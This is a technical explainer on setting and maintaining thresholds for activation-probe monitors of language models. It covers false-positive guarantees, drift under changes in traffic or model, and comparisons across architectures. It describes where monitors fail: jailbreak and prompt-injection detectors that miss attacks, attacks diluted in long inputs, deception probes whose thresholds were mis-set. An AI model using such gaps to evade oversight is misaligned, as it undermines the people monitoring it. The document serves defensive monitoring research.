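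Suppose 100 conversations score 0.3 and 60 of them are high-stakes. An operator who reads the scores as probabilities and flags everything above 0.5 will miss all 60. If harmless conversations rarely score above 0.2, the quantile rule will put the threshold there and catch the 60 high-stakes ones. If someone rescales the scores without changing their order, the quantile threshold moves with them and flags the same conversations.

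A calibrated probability also depends on the base rate, unlike a threshold's FPR. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a test set that is half positive, so a case with that score has 9 to 1 odds of being positive. If only one case in 10,000 is positive in real use, the same score gives odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

With probabilities that are correct for the real base rate, the threshold follows directly from the costs:

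flag if p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

Here c_false measures how bad a false alarm is, and c_miss how bad a missed case is. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, any case with more than about a 0.1% probability of showing the behaviour should be flagged. The quantile rule needs much less information, only a sample of scores from harmless cases.

### How much harmless data a guarantee needs

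The sample of harmless cases has to be large enough. Suppose an operator picks m harmless cases at random and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Future harmless cases may still score above it, and the operator wants to be confident that no more than a share α of them will.

Imagine the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to score below that point. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so if the cases are independent, the chance that all of them do is (1 − α)^m. Keeping this chance at or below δ requires

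m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, which gives these minimum sample sizes:

| FPR to guarantee | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Guaranteeing the FPR of 0.008% from the base-rate example would take about 37,000 cases.

These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and a threshold at the highest harmless score may miss most real cases. With more data, the operator can use a lower harmless score. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m harmless scores, its true FPR follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, however the scores are distributed. (If some scores are tied, the true FPR can only be lower.) *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this fact to pick the lowest threshold that gives 95% confidence that the true FPR is within the limit. With 100 harmless cases and a limit of 5%,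 that is the second-highest score. With 372 cases it is the twelfth-highest, which only 3% of the sample exceed, because 95% confidence requires a margin below the 5% limit.

Some guarantees hold only on average. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes a detector for signals hidden in generated text. Its threshold is the highest score among 512 cases without a signal. A new case without a signal from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 513, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 1/513, or 0.19%. This figure is an average over all the samples the researchers might have drawn, including unlucky ones that give too low a threshold. With 95% confidence, the 512 cases are enough to guarantee only that the false positive rate is below 0.58%.

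Tied scores can make a target FPR impossible to reach exactly. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score above 70 and another 4% score exactly 70. The threshold can then give an FPR of 2% or 6%, but nothing in between. Alfano and colleagues had this problem with language-model monitors that gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100. Probe scores have many decimal places, so ties are rare.

Independence is harder to achieve because passages from the same conversation tend to have similar scores. A thousand passages from ten conversations are therefore much closer to ten independent cases than to a thousand. The operator has to decide what one case is before counting cases.

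### What counts as one case

An AI agent may take many steps to complete a task, and a probe can raise an alarm at each one. If the FPR per step is p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm at 5% per step | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Real steps are rarely independent. With an FPR of 5% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step task is still 5% if the same harmless feature triggers the probe at every step or at none, but 50% if no task has more than one false alarm. An operator therefore can't work out from the FPR per step alone how many tasks the probe will interrupt.

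The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. The operator scores each harmless task by its highest-scoring step and applies the quantile rule to those scores. A 5% guarantee then requires 59 independent harmless tasks rather than 59 harmless steps.

Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds of their cyber-misuse probe in two stages. Harmless requests and harmless replies have different distributions of scores, so they first found a separate threshold for each that flagged 1% or 5% of harmless passages. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions, because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session. Long sessions give more chances for a false alarm, and half of the test sessions were longer than 19,000 tokens. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new sessions and flagged 5.44% of the harmless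 sessions.

Setting the threshold on tokens when a probe scores whole responses can distort a published result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at an FPR of 1%. The probe scores a response by averaging its tokens' scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. When Cooney and colleagues at AISI rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless responses and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. They could reproduce the published performance only by doing the same. When they set the threshold on whole responses, the TPR on a dataset of role-played deception fell from 96% to 73.2%.

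A threshold set from pooled tokens would normally be too high, because averages vary less than individual tokens do, so correcting it would raise the TPR. Here, surprisingly, the correct threshold was evidently higher, possibly because the responses differed in length. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 200 tokens each and score about 0, while two have five tokens each and score 3. The two short responses contribute 0.05% of the tokens, so they barely affect the pooled threshold. But they make up 2% of the responses, so they can raise a threshold set from response averages.

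Cooney and colleagues also note that the Apollo researchers themselves called the threshold unstable. Small changes, such as reading a different layer, could shift the true positive rate a lot.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied these requirements to monitors for four tasks. They predict whether a user's input is high-stakes, using the data of McKenzie and colleagues, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data, and whether a web agent will fail at a task in customer-management software. Gao set each threshold on harmless cases, with 95% confidence that the FPR would be at most 5% or 10%, and then ran the monitors on separate test data. These are the results for monitors that read only activations:

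| Prediction | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | FPR and TPR at the 5% threshold | FPR and TPR at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| Obeying a hidden instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Failing a web task | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao required a TPR of at least 80% at both thresholds, and no monitor reached it. The monitors failed for different reasons. For high-stakes inputs, the calibration set had only 69 harmless cases, so the threshold for a 5% FPR had to be set at the highest harmless score. The probe then flagged only 1% of harmless test cases, and a larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more high-stakes inputs. For web tasks, the calibration set had 23 harmless cases, but guaranteeing even a 10%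 FPR requires at least 29. Gao left that monitor switched off and did not count its lack of false alarms as a success.

Adding the activations to a text-only monitor still raised the true positive rate at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals.

Gao tested the monitor on AgentDojo, in which an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B uses tools such as email and Slack, and one of the tool results contains an instruction from an attacker. The monitor reads the agent's activations just after that result and predicts whether the agent will carry out the instruction. Gao ran each of the 82 cases ten times and took the highest score among the safe attempts and the highest among the unsafe ones, in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

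A secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 positive cases, and at its 10% threshold it caught four. The main monitor, which read only the last token, caught two at the 5% threshold.

The AUROC of 0.92 compares individual attempts, while the zero hits are counted by case, and the threshold has to allow for the highest score among as many as ten safe attempts. A system that ran each task once would need its own threshold and could perform differently. In a later check with thresholds reset each time, the monitor that read only the text caught 5 of 14 positive cases when Gao used one attempt per case and 2 of 38 when Gao used ten.

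The sample is also small. Catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true TPR of up to about 9%. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 positive cases, so the paper labels the result as having insufficient support. The AgentDojo test covers one type of attack, one layer of one model and four groups of tasks, and every hit at the 5% threshold came from the Slack tasks. Gao doesn't treat the four tasks as a representative sample, so the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

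At the 10% threshold, the main AgentDojo monitor flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%), even though calibration had given 95% confidence that the false positive rate would be at most 10%. If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two distributions therefore probably differed, in which case the calibration guarantee does not apply.

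## Does a threshold keep its false-alarm rate when the traffic or the model changes?

A threshold keeps its FPR only as long as harmless cases score as they did in the calibration set. New traffic or a new version of the model can change those scores. In published tests, thresholds set for an FPR of 1% or 5% often produced several times as many false alarms as intended. A few produced far fewer and missed more attacks.

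### A small shift in the scores

Suppose the harmless scores in the calibration set follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The quantile rule puts the threshold for an FPR of 1% at 2.33. Now suppose that real users' harmless messages resemble attacks slightly more than the calibration texts did, so their scores average 0.5. The share above 2.33 rises from 1% to 3.4%. Here are the realized FPRs for this and other changes:

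| Harmless scores in real use | Threshold set for 5% | Set for 1% | Set for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0.5 higher | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| Average 1 higher | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Average 0.5 lower | 1.6% | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| Same average, 1.5 times the spread | 13.6% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

When scores on text without the behaviour shift upward, the false-positive rate (FPR) grows most, proportionally, at strict thresholds. If those scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the FPR becomes 2.5 times as high for a threshold set at 5%, but almost 5 times as high for one set at 0.1%.

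If attack scores also rise by 0.5, every attack keeps its rank relative to the harmless cases, so AUROC stays the same and doesn't show the change. The TPR goes up, so the probe looks better to anyone who counts only the attacks it catches. Collecting more calibration data from the old source doesn't help, because the guarantees in the last section assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

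### From curated prompts to real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. The study used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. One detector was a linear probe, fitted by logistic regression on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Three others also use the model's internals. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, GradSafe compares the changes that training on each prompt would make to the model's weights, and HiddenDetect measures signs of refusal in the activations. The fifth, a baseline, measures only how unusual the text is.

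The researchers set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages, and on attacks from 12 families of jailbreaks. Finally, they set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
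|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting a threshold from 200 calibration prompts introduces some error, but by chance alone the actual false-positive rate would exceed about 9% only one time in 20. All eight of the probe's rates are higher than that.

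Part of the cause may be that 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training examples also came from Dolly. The probe had learned to give such prompts low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and the text baseline, which didn't use Dolly as reference data, also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four models. The rate can also fall below 5%, as it did on Mistral, where HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of the ToxicChat prompts.

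Recalibrating the threshold on ToxicChat brought the probe's FPR on new ToxicChat prompts below 6% for every model, but the probe then caught far fewer attacks. The Dolly threshold had caught more only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind, so the drop doesn't mean that recalibration made the probe worse.

With thresholds set for an FPR of 1% on real users' prompts, the best detector that reads the model's internals, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average across the 12 families. MTK had a higher average AUROC on the same model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. Detection also varied widely between families. Even with thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, the linear probe caught almost none of the SAA family on three of the four models. Each test set had only 500 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% is about five false alarms.

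New traffic can also worsen a probe's ranking of prompts, which recalibration cannot fix. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one collection at a time and tested on it. Several collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well in the first test by recognising which collection a prompt came from. Some of the drop may not be due to worse ranking, though, because Fomin pooled the scores of different probes, one for each held-out collection. A shift in one collection's scores would lower the pooled AUROC even if the ranking within that collection were perfect.

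### Long inputs and pooling

Prompts can also differ in length from those used for calibration. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly on short prompts and set the thresholds using only short ones. They tested the probes on long prompts, made by adding code from public repositories to a short request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

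The results depended heavily on how the probe pooled its token scores. The researchers tested mean, maximum and rolling pooling, which takes the highest average score among all runs of a fixed number of consecutive tokens.

Suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores 4 and every other token scores 0. The attack's mean score is 4 on its own, but only 800 / 900,000, or about 0.0009, inside a 900,000-token prompt. The rolling score and the maximum are still 4. A threshold low enough to catch a mean of 0.0009 would also flag any ordinary code whose mean was a thousandth higher than usual. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.7% of the short attacks but 99.1% of the long ones.

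The maximum has the opposite weakness. If one in a million harmless tokens scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of a false alarm. Rolling averages are a compromise, because a single stray token scoring 20 adds only 2 to the average of a ten-token window.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts |
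|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention, rolling | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Only the first two are linear probes. The others first pass each activation through a small neural network. An attention probe then gives each token a learned weight, but a million ordinary tokens can still outweigh a short attack. Instead of using these weights, MultiMax adds up the highest score from each of several scorers. The rolling attention probe applies the learned weights within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window score.

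Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. It caught 97% of the long attacks, and its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts was 1.2%, compared with 0.5% for mean pooling. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but raised the cost of training 22-fold. The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

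The weighted error from the last section would have been a poor guide here. The mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every long attack, yet its weighted error was 6.2%, lower than the 8.6% for the linear probe with a moving average. False alarms on ordinary traffic are weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so they mostly determined the result.

The error rates in the table come from test sets, not from the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

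Rolling averages can still cause false alarms on expert text, because a harmless question about a virus may contain the same technical terms as a dangerous one. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to average the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one cluster of alarming words is not enough to trigger an alarm. They also penalised uneven scores on harmless training texts. On conversations about biology, this raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 36% relative to earlier probes that score text as the model writes it. But they set the 1% threshold using the same harmless cases they tested on, so the result shows better separation but doesn't show that a threshold would keep its false-alarm rate on new traffic.

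### Anthropic's flag rate on production traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real traffic for a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In this cascade, a linear probe reads activations while the model writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier.

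From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring production traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including any real attacks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. That is reasonable as an upper limit, because false alarms can't outnumber flags and nearly all traffic is presumably harmless. However, the figure is for the two classifiers together. The probe's own false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5.5%, which is acceptable only because the probe doesn't block anyone by itself. A system that caught nothing would also have a low flag rate, so it matters that testers found only one serious vulnerability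 in about 198,000 attempts to break the system.

Cunningham and colleagues also give figures for two earlier systems that read only text. They had set both thresholds to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. On production traffic, one system flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so both had lower false-alarm rates there than on WildChat. Some groups of users can still get many more false alarms than the average. In an earlier comparison, a probe and text classifiers were all set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers.

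### How probes go stale when the model changes

Companies regularly update their models, which can change the activations that a probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the new activations.

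Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused drops this large much more often. They occurred in 43% of cases when Duan used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, and in 54% when Duan applied LoRA to a quantised model. About one fine-tuning case in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

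How much the updates hurt a probe depended on what it was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may partly explain the 57%. The cases overlap a lot, since they include the same probes at six layers and with five random samples of training data.

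The updated models usually still represented the concept, but the old probe's direction no longer matched it well. Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, while quantisation caused no comparable drop. Probes that describe each activation by its similarity to fixed reference examples lost less than 5 points on average. But He and colleagues found that probes fitted to the original models still reached an AUROC of about 0.99 after one kind of adversarial fine-tuning.

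### The same AUROC after an update, but 15 times the false alarms

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a probe's threshold still works after the model is updated. They fitted linear probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the next public version of the model. Their main results cover 16 updates in 18 tests, as they tested two of the updates on a second dataset.

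The FPR at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a check based on Duan's criteria would not have called any of the 18 probes stale. Here are the largest changes in each direction:

| Update | FPR afterwards, relative to before | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | about 15 times as high | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
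| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | about one eighteenth | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and an operator would notice the resulting complaints. The second case is harder to notice because the probe raises fewer false alarms while missing almost two thirds of harmful prompts.

The largest changes in the false-positive rate (FPR) mostly came from turning a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The FPR at least doubled in eight of these nine tests, but in only two of the other nine. After later training steps for two chat models, OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, the FPR was between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. The prompt format also differed between many of these tests, so the type of update may not be the only cause.

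As in the bell-curve example, stricter thresholds were less likely to keep their FPR. With thresholds set for an FPR of 5%, the rate doubled in five tests, compared with ten at the stricter setting. Changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change in FPR. Among 63 results for which Shire and Kim had registered predictions in advance, these two changes accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, and the change in the average alone did so in 73%.

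This gives operators a simple check that needs no new labels. They run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and calculate

estimated FPR = 1 − Φ((t − m) / s)

where t is the old threshold, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the new scores. If t is 2.33 and an update moves m from 0 to 0.8 and s from 1 to 1.2, the estimate rises from 1% to 10%. Shire and Kim raised an alarm if the estimate at least doubled or halved. Across the layers they tested in the first part of the study, this caught 92% of the cases where the real FPR had changed that much, and gave a false warning in 10% of the others. The AUROC check caught 2%. Simply counting how many stored prompts passed the old threshold worked about as well as the formula.

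### Resetting the threshold

The most direct remedy is to rescore the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and apply the quantile rule again. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For the Mistral chat model, where the old threshold had flagged 15% of harmless prompts, the TPR then fell from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% before the update. Most of the apparent improvement in detection had come from the threshold being too low.

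The threshold still needs to be reset after the probe's direction is repaired. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two such maps with the old threshold. AUROC held up, but one map left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. The other map, which only rotates the activations, missed by that much in 13 of 27 tests.

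Recalibrating on stored prompts can correct for a change in the model, but not in the traffic. Recalibrating on live traffic could correct for both, but that traffic is unlabelled. Suppose an operator wants an FPR of 1% and sets the threshold as if all traffic were harmless, when 0.5% of it is high-scoring attacks. Half of the flagged traffic is then attacks, so the real FPR is only about 0.5%, and the probe misses more attacks than it would at 1%.

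Another method flags the same share of traffic before and after the update. It works if the proportion of attacks stays constant, but fails during a wave of attacks. Suppose attacks make up 1% of traffic, and the probe flags 40% of those and 1% of everything else, about 1.4% of traffic in total. If attacks increase to 5% of traffic and the operator still flags 1.4%, the probe can catch at most 28% of them, even if every flag is correct. When Shire and Kim simulated such an increase on one dataset, the TPR fell to between 20% and 23%, and the FPR fell to less than a third of its target.

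People or models that adapt to a probe can also lower its hit rate, and resetting the threshold for false alarms does not prevent this.

### A common scale for different versions

Resetting one threshold is easy, but an operator may have many rules that depend on the same score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a method from the network company Cisco that converts every raw score to a scale based on the FPR. For each new release, the developers score a set of harmless cases and sort the results. If a raw score is the k-th highest of n, about k/(n + 1) of new harmless cases should reach it. The method interpolates between these points and then applies a fixed scale:

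| FPR at this score | Score on the common scale |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |

If 0.1% of harmless cases score above 2.1 in one release and above 3.4 in the next, rescaling maps both raw scores to 0.50. A rule that blocks everything above 0.50 then has the same target false-positive rate in both releases. But the second release may catch more or fewer attacks at that threshold, so the rescaled scores can't be used to judge which release is better or to compare separation between unrelated models.

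The evidence for this method comes from a fraud detector, not from probes. Berlin fitted the scale on 59,706 legitimate card payments and tested it on 139,315 others. The realized FPR was 1.02% for a target of 1%, 0.1005% for 0.1%, and 0.0093% for 0.01%. Both sets were random samples of the same data, scored by the same detector, so the test shows that the conversion works when neither the traffic nor the detector changes. It does not show how well the conversion would work if the traffic changed. Cisco states in its public description of the method that harmless traffic has to stay fairly constant between calibration and use.

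Estimating a low FPR also takes a lot of data. Berlin's rule for 95% confidence is

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

where p is the target FPR and r is the relative error allowed:

| Target FPR | Harmless cases for an error of ±50% | For ±10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 4 million |

These numbers are larger than the minimum sample sizes in the last section because they limit errors in both directions, while the earlier guarantee only keeps the FPR from being too high.

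### Different thresholds for different uses

A common scale makes it easier to use several thresholds. Cisco gives the example of blocking a request at 0.50, sending an alert at 0.30 and logging a note at 0.10. A false alarm that only logs a note does little harm, so the operator can accept one for every ten harmless requests.

Operators can also set separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic, as Alfano and colleagues did for requests and replies. Suppose 95% of harmless messages are everyday chat and 5% come from biology students. If a threshold flags 0.5% of the chat and 10.5% of the students' messages, its overall FPR is 1%, but the students get 21 times as many false alarms per message. A separate threshold for biology would remove this gap, but it would miss more attacks among biology questions, where some of the most dangerous requests are likely to be.

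The overall FPR can also change little after a model update while the probe flags far more prompts of one kind. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, its overall FPR rose by only 17% in relative terms. But it flagged more than twice as many prompts from XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

Each separate threshold needs its own calibration data. By Berlin's rule, ten groups with a target FPR of 1% would need 1,600 harmless cases each, or 16,000 in total, for an error of ±50%, and rare groups may never have that many. With too little data, Berlin's method extends the curve in a straight line beyond the lowest FPR that the sample can support, but there is no evidence that the resulting value is right.

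The alternative is to abstain, as Gao did with the web-task monitor that had only 23 harmless cases for calibration. Similarly, Shire and Kim's rule sets the threshold to infinity if no score meets the target, so the probe flags nothing. Abstaining avoids unpredictable false alarms, but it leaves those cases unmonitored unless the operator sends them to another check.

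## Can separation scores be compared across model architectures?

Activation scales differ between models, so raw gaps cannot be compared directly. Cohen's d and AUROC have no units, so they can be compared in principle. The comparison is fair only if researchers use the same texts for every model, keep the test texts out of training, and choose the direction and layer by the same rule. Even then, a low d may come from a few noisy dimensions rather than a weak representation of the behaviour.

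### What differs between models

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a middle layer of three models. A typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Models can work at such different scales because each layer first normalises its input by dividing the activation by its size.

If two models' activations differ only in scale, a difference-in-means probe will have a different raw gap but the same d and AUROC. A logistic regression probe's d and AUROC could still differ, because training usually penalises the length of w. Larger activations need a shorter w to produce the same scores, so the same penalty restrains the probe less.

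Some models also have a few activation values that are far larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds them at every token in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, and finds that they are larger in larger models.

| Difference between models | Effect on the raw gap | Effect on Cohen's d and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | Gap grows in proportion | None for difference in means, but a fixed penalty in logistic regression gets weaker |
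| A few very large entries | These entries can dominate the gap | Both often fall for difference in means, because the entries add noise |
| Width | Chance differences add up over more entries | Both rise on the training texts |
| Number of layers | Gap can grow as layers add to the residual stream | With more layers to choose from, the best one looks better by luck |
| Tokeniser | The probe may read a different piece of a word, or pool more scores | Either can rise or fall |
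| Chat template | The last token may be a marker instead of the user's last word | Either can rise or fall |
| Normalisation | Gap depends on whether the probe reads before or after it | Texts can change order, because each activation has its own divisor |

A chat template is the set of markers that a model expects around each message. To keep templates and tokenisers from affecting the comparison, Sadeghi and Becker used plain text without templates and cut half-sentences at a word boundary, so that the last token fell on the same word in every model. Prompts can also affect some models more than others. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that differences in means mostly reflect a general signal that the prompt has changed, and that this signal is weaker in Llama-4 than in the other models.

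A difference between architectures can mostly disappear after correcting for the length of activations. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares models by a measure of how they use their layers. Gemma-3-12B was 17% above the reference value, and Qwen 3.5-9B was 41% below it. Rescaling all tokens' activations to the same length put Gemma 34% below the reference and Qwen 44% below. A Gemma-3-4B with random weights did not show the anomaly seen before rescaling, so architecture alone can't explain it.

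### High AUROC, low Cohen's d

The self-harm study by Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros shows that two measures can rank the same models differently. The study used 400 social media posts from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from SH-Detection, with half of each set about self-harm. The raw gap ranged from 3.1 for Llama 3.2-1B on X-Sensitive to 6,767 for Gemma-3-4B on SH-Detection. These two figures come from different datasets as well as different models, but most of the difference must be scale, since the corresponding values of d are 1.26 and 1.18.

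The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe on held-out posts, and d for the difference-in-means direction at the same layer. The last column gives the AUROC that this d would imply if the scores were normally distributed.

| Dataset | Model | Probe AUROC | Cohen's d | AUROC implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Sensitive | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
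| | Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| SH-Detection | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.923 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.952 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| | Llama 3.2-3B | 0.972 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.969 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

Gemma's narrow lead in AUROC on X-Sensitive means little, because the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across test splits for Gemma and the two Llama models. Gemma's low d is less likely to be noise, since it appears on both datasets. The AUROC implied by d is within 0.05 of the measured AUROC for the other three models, but for Gemma it is 0.12 too low on X-Sensitive and 0.17 too low on SH-Detection.

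One direction is enough to separate Gemma's self-harm texts, since a logistic regression probe scores texts along a single direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.969. The low d shows only that the difference in means is not that direction. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude instead that the signal is spread across the activation space and not concentrated in one direction. But spreading the signal over many entries would not by itself make the difference in means the wrong direction. If every entry were equally noisy, the difference in means would be the best direction no matter how many entries carried the signal.

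Unequal noise can produce the same pattern even when the signal is concentrated. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in an entry with a standard deviation of 1, and by 20 in a second, uncorrelated entry with a standard deviation of 100. The difference in means points almost entirely along the second entry, so a probe using that direction has a d of only 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.56. A probe that mostly ignored the second entry would have a d of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92.

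Something similar happens in Gemma-3-12B. Sadeghi and Becker compared difference in means with a partly whitened direction:

direction ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the amount of whitening, from nearly full whitening when λ is very small to difference in means when it is very large. On held-out texts, difference in means separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.596 and positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of 0.631. The best partly whitened directions reached 0.968 and 0.978. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for Gemma-3, where scaling each entry to the same variance raised a recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735.

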